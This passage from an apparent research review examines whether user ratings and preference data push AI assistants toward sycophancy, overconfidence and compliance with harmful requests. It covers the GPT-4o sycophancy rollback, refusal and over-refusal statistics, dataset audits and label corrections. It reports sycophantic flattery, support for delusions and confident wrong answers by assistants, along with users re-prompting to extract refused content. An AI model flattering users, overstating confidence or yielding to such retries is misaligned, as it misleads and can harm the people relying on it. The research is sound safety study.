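An average can also hide opposite effects on different prompts, as Shapira and colleagues found with sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 sometimes gave different verdicts on responses with no apparent difference between them. This noise pulls the result for the real reward model towards zero, but it doesn't affect the artificial selectors in the same way because they use the verdicts directly.

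The published examples raise a different doubt. In one, a user has work to finish, hasn't eaten by early afternoon and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". The first response tells them to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. The second also recommends eating first, but adds that the user knows their situation best and asks which option sounds more doable. The reward model scored the first response 0.838 and the second −0.139. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the first about 73% of the time.

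Many people would agree with them. The user asked for a decision, and the advice was harmless. Three other examples involve a toddler's tantrum, a child upset by a divorce and a roommate who pays bills late. In each, the higher-scoring response is more directive, but the two responses give similar advice. This report defines risky responses by their expected harm, and it isn't clear that the directive ones are riskier by that definition. The researchers chose these examples to show the reward model favouring disempowerment, so they don't represent the whole set, which also includes conspiracy theories and paranoid beliefs. In those cases, confidently agreeing with the user could do real damage. A reward model that favours directness in the first kind of case and accuracy in the second could produce a flat average without being badly flawed.

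The reward model's scores may differ from the thumbs ratings because other training data cancelled the users' bias, or because the model scored invented prompts while users rated real conversations. Telling these explanations apart would require having both users and the reward model rate the same conversations.

### What users do after a refusal

Refusals are the safer responses that users are most likely to resent. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compared refusals with answers to almost the same request, a comparison that the thumbs data do not allow.

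The method relies on randomness in language models' output. A model usually picks each word partly by chance, so it may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil the same request in another. In one pair from the data, two people sent Vicuna-13b an identical request for a violent speech by a gangster. The model refused one, who left, and answered the other, who kept chatting. Across thousands of conversations, this amounts to a natural experiment in which chance partly decides who gets refused.

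Kireyev used two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and kept those whose first message had at least a slight sign of risk according to an automated moderation tool. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. The outcome was whether the user sent another message. The effect of interest is:

average of (Y if refused − Y if answered), over conversations the model refused

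Y is 1 if the user continues the conversation and 0 if not. When the model refuses, the data don't show whether the user would have continued after an answer, so this has to be estimated from similar conversations that the model answered. The main estimate uses each message's content and moderation score to predict the probability that the model would refuse, and the probabilities that the user would continue after a refusal and after an answer. Kireyev then corrects errors in these predictions using what users did. As a check, he also matched near-duplicate messages, and the results were usually close.

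The study covers 15 models, four of them on two groups of users, giving 19 cases. Thirteen had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the chance that the user would send another message. The largest drop was 17.4 percentage points, for the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and the smallest was 2.9 points, for GPT-4o on a sample chosen for its risky requests.

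In the other six, Kireyev could not distinguish the effect from zero:

| Model and users | Estimated change (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b, without chat training | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, general users | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| Koala-13b | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, risky requests | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
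| GPT-3.5-turbo, risky requests | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

The result for GPT-4.1-mini is more reassuring because its interval is narrow enough to rule out a loss of even one point. For GPT-4o-mini on risky requests, the true effect could be zero or a loss of more than ten points.

Users whom Koala-13b refused were 21 points less likely to continue than users it answered. After adjustment for what the user wrote, the difference was 3 points. Most of the original gap existed because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. The thumbs ratings of Claude conversations have not been adjusted in this way, so some of their gap could have a similar cause, though there is no way to know how much.

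Leaving a conversation is also not a rating, since a user may leave because the answer was exactly what they needed, or stay because they are frustrated. The second pattern is clear among GPT-3.5-turbo users. When they wrote something after a refusal, they repeated the request or pressed harder 78% of the time. Of all follow-ups, 41% were empty messages, which prompt the model to try again and often get the content it had refused. The positive estimate for this model comes largely from the same people trying repeatedly, and it falls to 1.9 points when the comparison uses only pairs of different users.

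For a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023, the penalty for refusing was 16.6 points when the refusal was short and 9.6 when it was long. Refusal length was not randomised, so this is only a hint that people may partly be reacting to how the model refuses. If so, a developer could reduce the penalty without making the model comply more often.

The method cannot show how users would react to answers that an assistant always refuses to give, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, and these are the cases where knowing would matter most. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of the risky requests, and for many of them refusal was so predictable that there were too few similar answered requests for comparison.

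Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, and many users of these research sites were enthusiasts and testers. Across the three dated GPT-4 versions, the estimated loss fell from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points over ten months, so the figures may be a poor guide to current assistants. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points with general users and 2.9 with the sample of risky requests, which suggests that the loss depends on who is asking as well as on the model. Refused and answered requests could also differ in hidden ways, such as a writing style that the content measure missed. In six of the thirteen cases, such a difference would overturn the result only if it changed the odds of refusal between matched requests more than threefold.

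Within these limits, the evidence suggests that some groups of users dislike refusals, which is consistent with votes against refusals on the comparison site Chatbot Arena. It doesn't show that these users prefer harm, because the moderation threshold was low, and some of the refused requests were probably harmless and should have been answered.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Departures like these can influence an assistant without entering a reward model. Before release, OpenAI gives promising models to a small number of users in an A/B test, in which different users get different versions. The company then compares users' thumbs ratings, choices between paired answers and use of the product. A version that refuses less or flatters more could do better on all of these measures.

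The best-documented case of user approval affecting a deployed assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), many users reported that the assistant had become excessively flattering and even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI later said that the assistant had also encouraged anger and impulsive actions.

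By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In the second, more detailed explanation, published on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

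OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy under control. It says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had "likely" amplified the shift. It also says the ratings are informative, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so in general.

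The two posts differ on how new it was to use ratings. The April post describes thumbs feedback as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the May post calls the reward based on it additional. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other way, but the company doesn't explain the difference. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, took the May post to mean that OpenAI had never used such a reward before. He called including thumbs data at all "risky" because he doubted that anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

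### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although company researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a release focused on harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, but those tests did not reveal the problem either.

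The A/B test also looked good, since users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

The main warning came from expert testers, who talked to the model to judge whether it behaved as intended. Some said it felt slightly off, but they did not mention sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh this vague concern against favourable results from tests and users. It released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

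User approval thus entered the process twice, as a reward in training and as a reason to release the result. This arrangement is poor at catching sycophancy, because if training makes a model more pleasing at the expense of accuracy, the model will score better on a test of whether users are pleased. Choosing between versions by A/B test also works rather like best-of-N applied to whole models. The more versions a company compares this way, the more it selects for whatever users like, even if it uses no ratings in training.

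An average over all users also changes little when only a few are harmed. Severe reality distortion potential occurred in one in 1,300 Claude conversations. If severe cases were equally common here, and every affected user switched from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, the overall positivity rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In practice, many of them might still click thumbs-up.

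Users did help to expose the problem, however. OpenAI monitored their feedback during the two days after the rollout, and public complaints were widespread. People who criticised the assistant's flattery in their own words gave the company information that it could not get from counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some users strongly disliked the sycophancy, but the aggregate measures that OpenAI relied on before release didn't show this.

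### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as possible grounds for blocking a release. It committed to blocking releases over such problems on expert judgment, even when A/B tests looked favourable. This addresses the decision it had got wrong, since testers' doubts would no longer need quantitative evidence to be taken into account.

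Other measures depend more on how OpenAI carries them out. It planned an optional testing phase in which interested users could comment before release. They could provide the kind of detailed criticism that exposed the April update's problems. But volunteers may like the product more than most users do, and if they give only quick reactions, their feedback would have the same weakness as the first round.

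The April post also promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with advice that people come to regret, but it may not help with false beliefs. Most of the Claude users who had acted on a distorted view of reality still held that view and expressed no regret, so they might well have given another thumbs-up if asked a month later.

### Why the case cannot isolate the cause

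OpenAI's assistant became sycophantic after the company added thumbs ratings, which is consistent with the theory. But several other things changed at the same time, and the changes may have caused the sycophancy only in combination.

Suppose the main reward scores agreeable answers 0.3 points lower than candid ones, while users' ratings score them 0.4 points higher. If the ratings make up 30% of the total reward and the main reward makes up the other 70%, agreeable answers still score 0.09 points lower overall, so training would tend to discourage them. Now suppose memory makes agreement feel more personal, and users' preference for it doubles to 0.8 points. Agreeable answers then score 0.03 points higher overall.

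In this invented example, adding the ratings alone would have been safe. Adding memory alone would also have been safe, because without the ratings the users' stronger preference would never have affected the reward. The problem required both changes, so there is no good way to say what share of the blame belongs to the ratings. OpenAI describes this general kind of case, since it says each change had looked beneficial by itself.

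The rollback removed all the changes together, so it doesn't show which one caused the sycophancy. The system prompt reduced the behaviour, but that doesn't show where it came from either. GPT-4o may also have tended towards sycophancy before the update, as people inside OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

To separate the effects of just the three changes it names, OpenAI would have to train eight versions of the model, one for each combination of feedback, memory and fresher data, and test them on the same prompts. A smaller experiment would repeat the full update, leaving out only the thumbs reward. If the resulting model were no more sycophantic than the one before the update, the reward would have been necessary for the failure, though perhaps not enough to cause it alone. OpenAI reports no such comparison in either post, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

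## Evidence from preference datasets and reward models

Unlike thumbs ratings, which cover only one answer, pairwise preference datasets can show whether raters chose the riskier of two answers. But they contain only the two answers and the choice, so researchers still have to work out which answers were risky and what the raters were responding to, often across a hundred thousand pairs or more.

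Researchers have usually chosen a trait in advance, such as length or flattery, and checked whether raters favoured it. This approach can only confirm biases that someone has already thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, instead used an algorithm to find how paired answers differ in seven public datasets, and then checked which differences predicted the raters' choices.

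### How the method works

The method starts with embeddings, which are lists of numbers (1,536 per text here) that a language model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's captures how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret the resulting numbers.

A sparse autoencoder then breaks this difference into parts. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from only a few active components, which pushes each component towards one recognisable kind of difference. Movva and colleagues trained a 32-component autoencoder on each dataset. About four of these components, or features, are active for a typical pair, and a feature's sign shows which answer has more of it.

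To name a feature, the researchers showed a language model five answer pairs with high values for that feature and asked how the answers in each pair differed. Typical descriptions were "uses emojis" and "refuses user's request". A second model then read 300 other pairs and marked which answer in each fitted the description better. The researchers kept the feature only if these marks correlated reliably with the feature's values.

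The last step is a regression of the rater's choice on the feature:

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a very simple reward. The feature's value is positive if answer A has more of it and negative if answer B does, and β measures how strongly it predicts the choice. Raters often favour longer answers, and refusals tend to be short, so without the length term a dislike of short answers could be mistaken for a dislike of refusals.

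The paper reports each result as a change in win rate. If refusing changes the win rate by −31 percentage points, then when only one of two equally long answers refuses, it wins 31 points less often than the other. The two rates must add up to 100%, so the refusing answer wins about 34.5% of the time and the other 65.5%.

The researchers removed mathematics, coding and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. On the remaining questions, the method still can't distinguish definite answers that are right from those that are wrong. The features achieve 93% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing on LMArena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, so they miss most of what drove the HH-RLHF raters' choices.

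### What raters favoured

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, lets visitors compare answers from two models. PRISM and Community Alignment contain conversations about people's values, and PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on harmful requests. Unlike the others, the Reddit data consist of comments written by people and the votes of other readers. The table shows the features most relevant to risk, and its last column gives the share of pairs in which each feature is active.

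| Dataset | The answer... | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | is cautious and noncommittal | −21 | 22% |
| LMArena | avoids sexual roleplay or descriptions | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | engages with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
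| HH-RLHF | gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 | 24% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | asserts a definitive opinion | −8 | 23% |
| Reddit | is definitive and unqualified | +8 | 12% |
| Community Alignment | promotes traditional, cautious choices | +17 | 20% |

These datasets don't show a general preference for risk. LMArena users voted against refusals and caution, while raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF voted against answers that helped with harmful requests. In log-odds, LMArena votes favour the answer that doesn't refuse by 0.64, while ratings favour the answer that refuses by 0.28 in HH-RLHF and 0.71 in PKU-SafeRLHF. If every comparison were a mixed pair in which refusing was the safe choice, the mixed-pair tilt would be positive (towards risk) in LMArena and negative in the other two.

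HH-RLHF raters penalised expressions of uncertainty as heavily as help with violence. These preferences may come from different people, because separate raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness. A model trained on both sets of ratings might learn to refuse dangerous requests and otherwise sound sure of itself. Movva and colleagues similarly warn that a model could learn never to express uncertainty, even if raters only wanted a useful answer where one was possible. They connect this with earlier work which found that training on HH-RLHF makes models more overconfident.

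PRISM raters disliked definitive opinions and disliked evasion at least as much. Declining to express an opinion on a controversial topic lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, and expressing uncertainty instead of answering lowered it by 10. A neutral discussion of religion raised it by 9. These raters apparently wanted the model to engage with the subject without taking sides, a preference that doesn't fit on a single scale from timid to confident.

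Community Alignment shows the clearest preference for prudent advice. Its raters favoured conventional choices and, by 13 points, advice to prepare gradually before acting. However, they also preferred answers with optimistic framing and no criticism, by 12 points. The first two preferences would help someone deciding whether to put their savings into a restaurant, but the third would hurt them.

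### Why the datasets disagree

The datasets disagree partly because their raters differ and receive different instructions. LMArena users write their own requests and are not asked to consider harm. Someone who asks for a violent story presumably wants one, and so would see a refusal as a failure. In HH-RLHF, some raters were assigned to judge harmlessness. On Reddit, most voters did not ask the question, and the researchers kept only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the loser.

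Raters given the same instructions can have different preferences. In Community Alignment, raters' preferences for traditional, cautious choices and for gradual preparation varied in strength by country. A developer who hires raters in one country may therefore get a more cautious reward model than one who uses the same guidelines but hires elsewhere.

The two datasets also have different kinds of prompts. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion, where a definitive opinion may seem presumptuous. A Reddit user asking how to fix a leaking tap would probably want a definitive answer. People in both datasets could therefore have the same preferences, despite the −8 in one and the +8 in the other.

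Datasets also differ in the answers people chose between. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions to talk about values, but the two datasets have quite different features. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, which often differed in whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment used one model and told it to write four answers with diverse values, so its answers differ mainly in content, such as whether a travel suggestion is cheap or luxurious.

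Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preferences" for the features that vary between the answers in a dataset. If both answers in every pair comply, or both refuse, the choices cannot show what raters think of refusals. None of the Community Alignment features concerns refusing a harmful request, so the dataset shouldn't count as evidence either way. A developer who wants to know whether raters favour risk needs enough pairs in which one answer complies and the other refuses.

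To check whether the conflicts arose only because the features were worded differently, the researchers used a language model to look for a set of general features in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Many conflicts remained. For example, Reddit readers favoured a critical stance that emphasised harms and negative consequences, while Community Alignment raters disliked it. Reddit readers may be more willing to see bad news given because someone else asked the question.

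Developers often combine several datasets for training, and the combined data may match no group's preferences. In an equal mix of refusal pairs from LMArena and HH-RLHF, the complying answer would win about 54% of the time, compared with 65.5% in LMArena alone and 43% in HH-RLHF alone. A reward model that reflected only this average would slightly favour compliance with requests that one group of raters wanted answered and the other wanted refused.

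### What LMArena users vote against

Pasch (2025) used a different method to study refusals on the same site. He trained a classifier on hand-labelled answers to distinguish ethical refusals from refusals made because the model lacked an ability or information, then applied it to almost 50,000 prompts and their answers. Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons, compared with 36% for ordinary answers.

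The first figure is well below 50% because users can declare a tie. If two ordinary answers each win 36% of the time, about 28% of comparisons end in ties. Assuming ties are equally common when one answer is an ethical refusal, the refusal would win about one in nine of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. This is a much larger effect than the −31 points above, but it covers only clear ethical refusals. The autoencoder's feature is active in 16% of pairs, but a language model found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so the feature must also be active for many answers that stop short of refusing.

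As Kireyev points out, Pasch makes no causal adjustment. Pairwise votes avoid some of the problems of thumbs ratings because the same person judges both answers to the same prompt. But models that refuse more often may also write worse or sound more preachy. Some comparisons will also be between two refusals, which gives the user little reason to call either the winner.

Whether the votes favour harm depends on what the models refused. Movva and colleagues found that, in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the refusals were correct and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe alternative. Their four published examples are all requests for fiction on sexual or grotesque themes. In one pair, the stated reason for the refusal is a detailed focus on an underage character's body and bodily functions. In another, the chosen answer hints at cannibalism after a plane crash. Many developers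 would want their assistants to decline such requests. However, a distasteful story poses a different kind of risk from working instructions for a weapon, and the examples don't show how users would vote on such instructions.

Dislike of refusals doesn't explain all of these results. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions had a win rate 14 points lower even after the researchers controlled for refusals, and removing every pair with an explicit refusal left the effect unchanged. But a separate feature for producing explicit or erotic content instead of refusing changed the win rate by only 1 point. Short labels describe these features imperfectly, and two features with similar labels can pick out different conversations.

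A second research group used language models to describe and cluster the data and also found that many LMArena votes conflict with safety. The finding is therefore less likely to be an artifact of the autoencoder.

These votes can influence assistants even if no one trains on them, because developers and customers watch the LMArena ranking. To measure the effect of anti-refusal votes on that ranking, Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 votes in which the refusal feature was strongest and recalculated the scores. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high scores tended to lose the most, which suggests that they refused less often. If so, a developer who picks the version that scores highest on LMArena would be selecting for compliance.

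### Raters who choose the safer answer

LMArena is only one of the seven datasets, and raters in others often chose the safer answer. PKU-SafeRLHF is especially useful because its raters judged separately which answer in each pair was more helpful and which was safer. Researchers can therefore count how often the more helpful answer was also the less safe one, instead of inferring the conflict from a single choice.

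Merging the two judgments loses this information. Movva and colleagues used a merged version of the dataset, in which an answer lost 34 points for fulfilling a harmful request and 30 for explaining how to commit or hide wrongdoing. The same raters could have judged the dangerous answer more helpful in most of the pairs behind these figures, but a developer who saw only the merged version might conclude that raters simply dislike dangerous help.

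Suppose that in 100 mixed pairs, raters judge the harmful answer more helpful in 60 but safer in only 5. The tilt is 0.405 towards the harmful answer on helpfulness and 2.94 towards the safe answer on harmlessness. If a developer trains a separate reward model on each judgment, the total reward favours the safe answer as long as harmlessness gets more than about 12% of the weight. Without harmlessness judgments, the reward favours the harmful answer, much as in the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues.

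Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, concluded that refusal alone is not a strong factor in people's preferences. They found refusals in 72 to 73% of both the chosen and the rejected answers in HH-RLHF. They also trained a reward model with and without an indicator for refusals. Including the indicator raised the model's score on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, only from 0.74 to 0.76. Adding a toxicity score instead raised it to 0.80.

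This is consistent with the 14-point effect in the same dataset, because the feature for engaging with violent or illegal requests is active in only 9% of pairs. If the refusing answer were chosen in 57% of those pairs and rejected in 43%, refusals would be only about 1.3 percentage points more common among chosen answers than among rejected ones over the whole dataset.

The refusal rate, above 70%, also looks too high. HH-RLHF contains many ordinary requests, which suggests that the detector counted far more than refusals. One possible reason is that Oprea and Bâra included the earlier conversation in each response. They report an average length of 956 characters for chosen responses, which seems long for a single reply in this dataset. Because the earlier conversation is identical for both answers, a refusal in it would then count for both and hide any difference between the final replies.

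Two of their examples show how mixed the raters' choices are. In one, a user says that drinking a lot makes them feel better. The rater chose the safer answer, which suggests deep breathing instead of alcohol when the user is stressed, over one in which the assistant says it is glad they enjoy drinking. In the other, a user wants to play a prank on a classmate. The chosen answer recommends finding someone gullible and tricking them into handing over a wallet or phone, and the rejected one recommends filling a locker with dog mess. Both answers are bad, but the chosen one is arguably worse because it describes a theft.

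### What a reward model can learn by accident

Movva and colleagues stress that their features predict choices but may not cause them. In their best example, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points in Community Alignment, although 75% of the raters described themselves as left-leaning or centrist. These answers seem to have lost because sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. Someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit was advised to rent one or buy second-hand, and someone who wanted help building a website got advice about renewable energy.

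A reward model trained on these pairs might still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where the user needs it. The same could happen with safety warnings. If most warnings in a dataset appear in answers to harmless questions, raters will reasonably reject them as padding. The reward model could then penalise a warning about mixing two medicines, even though the same raters would have welcomed it.

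Whether a feature caused the raters' choice may not matter much for predicting an assistant's behaviour, but it matters a great deal for fixing the problem. If raters dislike caution itself, the developer needs different instructions or different raters, but if they dislike only pointless caution, the developer needs more pairs in which caution is useful.

### Agreement and confidence

Much of the work on reward models began with sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used a language model to label pairs of answers from HH-RLHF for a list of features, then estimated each feature's importance with the others held constant. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of the raters' choices. In further tests, both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

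The assistants in that study are now several generations old, but the public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested still favoured agreement on a large minority of prompts. Anthropic's test of one of its own reward models gave a more neutral result.

Movva and colleagues did not find agreement with the user among the features in HH-RLHF. This is weak evidence against the earlier result, because their embeddings cover the answers but not the prompt. If two answers to a question about vaccines make different claims, the method has no information about which claim the user already believed. Adding information about how the prompt and the answers relate improved prediction more on HH-RLHF than on most other datasets, so some of what those raters cared about depends on how well the answer fits the request.

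The effect of expressed confidence is easier to study in a reward model than in its training data, because an experimenter can change the confidence and leave the rest of the answer alone. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached high or low confidence ratings to answers and found that reward models tended to score the high-confidence versions better, regardless of the quality of the answer. An assistant trained against such a reward model gets more reward for claiming to be sure, whether or not it is right.

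Unlike the dataset audits, this test supports a causal conclusion, at least about the reward models. If two versions of an answer differ only in the stated confidence, the confidence must explain the difference in score. The test does not show where the bias came from. Human raters rarely see answers that end in a numerical rating of the model's certainty, so the reward models may have extended a preference for assertive wording to an unfamiliar format. Leng and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce the problem by training the reward model on answers with confidence ratings or by adjusting the reward during optimisation.

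### Changing a few hundred labels

If raters' choices contain an unwanted preference, a developer can correct the labels before training. Movva and colleagues tried this on LMArena. They took the pairs with the strongest refusal feature, where one model had refused and the other had usually produced unsafe content, and swapped the winner and loser. They then trained a small reward model on the altered data and tested it on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model gives the best answer the highest score.

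When trained on the original votes, the reward model picked the right answer on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A score so far below chance means the model had learned to score wrong answers higher. After the researchers swapped 1,000 labels, its accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its results in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

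The corrected reward model is better at ranking fixed answers, but the researchers did not use it to train an assistant. It still got more than half of the safety questions wrong. Swapping a label is also a stronger step than deleting it, since it trains the model on the opposite of what the user said. This may be justified for clearly harmful content, but a careless version would also reverse votes against needless refusals.

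In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem with a different kind of feedback. They wanted to train a reward model on ordinary conversations without asking for ratings, so they used each user's next message as feedback on the previous answer. If a user replies that the code doesn't work, for example, the answer was probably bad. They took the conversations from WildChat and used a language model to sort the replies into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction.

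Written replies are positive far less often than thumbs ratings. In a sample of 10,000 replies, about 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, whereas nearly 80% of the Claude ratings discussed earlier were thumbs-up. People seem to show approval by clicking a button but put their complaints in writing, so the form of the feedback alone can change what a developer believes users think.

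Because explicit praise was rare, Peng and colleagues also counted relevant follow-up questions as a sign of satisfaction. This is reasonable for someone learning statistics, but more worrying for a user who is developing a false belief in a conspiracy, because each question about it would count in favour of the answer that encouraged the belief. Peng and colleagues didn't test for this.

They did deal with complaints about refusals. When an assistant correctly declines a dangerous request, the user often objects, and the sorting step records a bad answer. Peng and colleagues had a language model review the negative replies and decide whether the refusal had been justified. It corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the final 186,000. They then trained another version of the reward model without this correction and compared the two on a benchmark:

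| Version of the reward model | Accuracy where refusing is right | Accuracy where answering is right |
|---|---|---|
| With corrected labels | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the correction | 28.5% | 97.0% |

When users' complaints were left uncorrected, they produced a reward model that preferred the dangerous answer in most cases where the assistant should have refused. A few hundred complaints in a large dataset were enough, and the users did not have to be malicious. This is some of the most direct evidence that ordinary user feedback can teach a reward model to favour a risky response.

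The correction made the reward model much better at recognising a justified refusal but 25 points worse at recognising when an ordinary question deserved an answer, a drawback the paper does not discuss. The average of the two figures rises from about 63% to 81%, so the correction looks worthwhile if both errors matter equally. It might not be worthwhile for a company whose users mostly ask harmless questions.

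Both experiments changed roughly 1% of the labels or far fewer, yet they greatly altered how the reward model treated refusals, probably because refusals are rare and look alike. Thousands of pairs bear on whether an answer should be clear or well organised, so no small group of them determines what the model learns about those qualities. Only a few pairs bear on refusing a dangerous request, and the model learns how to score such refusals entirely from those. The bias is therefore easy to introduce by accident and fairly easy to remove if somebody looks for it.

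Feedback from real users also had advantages. The larger version of the reward model did better than seven of the eight conventional ones on a test of choosing correct answers over attractive but wrong ones, and better than all eight on the hardest set. Peng and colleagues suggest that people complain when an answer is long and mistaken, however polished it looks. Someone who tries to run faulty code discovers a fault that a paid rater reading two answers side by side may miss. Peng and colleagues also found that, for the same amount of data, feedback from more users produced a better reward model.

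The researchers then trained an assistant with this reward model, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and open-ended writing. None measured safety, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant became more likely to help with dangerous requests or to refuse ordinary ones.

### When a model decides which refusals are justified

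Correcting the labels depends on a language model's judgment of which refusals were right, and that judgment has its own bias. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than human users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, such as an assistant explaining that it has no access to live data.

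Pasch calls this a moderation bias, but the comparison can't show which side is mistaken. Users may rate refusals too low because they wanted the content, or the model may rate them too high because developers trained it to refuse. The disagreement does suggest that replacing human votes with AI feedback will probably push an assistant towards refusal where human votes would push it towards compliance. Some of the 25 points that WildReward lost on ordinary questions may have come from a judge that favoured the assistant too readily.

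## Experiments on what people prefer in an answer

Researchers have varied how confident an answer sounds, whether it agrees with the user and whether it refuses, and then compared people's reactions. People often preferred the version that looked riskier, but in some experiments the version they preferred wasn't risky at all.

### Confident wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first asked what a single quality score measures. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of online workers marked each text for ten kinds of error. A separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

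Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other error. Factual errors and misstatements of information from the request lowered it much less. Harmfulness had no measurable effect, but this is weak evidence about risk because harmful texts made up less than 1% of the sample.

Factual errors count for so little partly because they take work to find. The workers agreed much more about which texts were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about which contained factual errors (0.64). Their overall impression of a text also affected how they judged its details. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a text written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual, although its facts hadn't changed.

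The main experiment tested whether confident wording has a similar effect. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively and persuasively or cautiously and uncertainly. They collected 7,200 annotations on 1,500 answers, with separate groups judging errors, quality and assertiveness. For each type of error, the researchers also checked 300 answers themselves.

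Workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. On average, they thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without a style instruction, but the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality score. This is weaker evidence that people like confidence for its own sake, because the hidden instructions changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction was to write as if the model didn't know the topic, and refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, for example, the cautious model said it didn't know much about that, then described ordinary gin and got the distillation wrong, which would lower the answer's rating whatever its tone.

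The finding about missed errors is better supported. The researchers left out refusals and compared the workers' judgments with their own, which they concede were not strictly unbiased.

The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly, while the cautious one produced the lowest scores. People may therefore dislike doubt more than they like certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe") or emphasise certainty ("I'm 100% certain") and found the same asymmetry.

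Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic certainty was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. In direct comparisons, raters preferred plain statements, which they chose 9% more often than emphatic ones. They chose texts expressing doubt 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

These differences are small, and one of the four datasets is synthetic, so some of its choices may not have been made by people. Training could still enlarge the differences. If the 9% is a gap between win rates, plain answers beat doubtful ones 54.5% of the time, a lead of 0.18 in log-odds. Under the formula from the theory section, a pressure of 5 would then multiply the odds of a plain answer by about 2.5. Reward models can also learn the preference. Those tested in *One Bias After Another* (2026) scored direct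 wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

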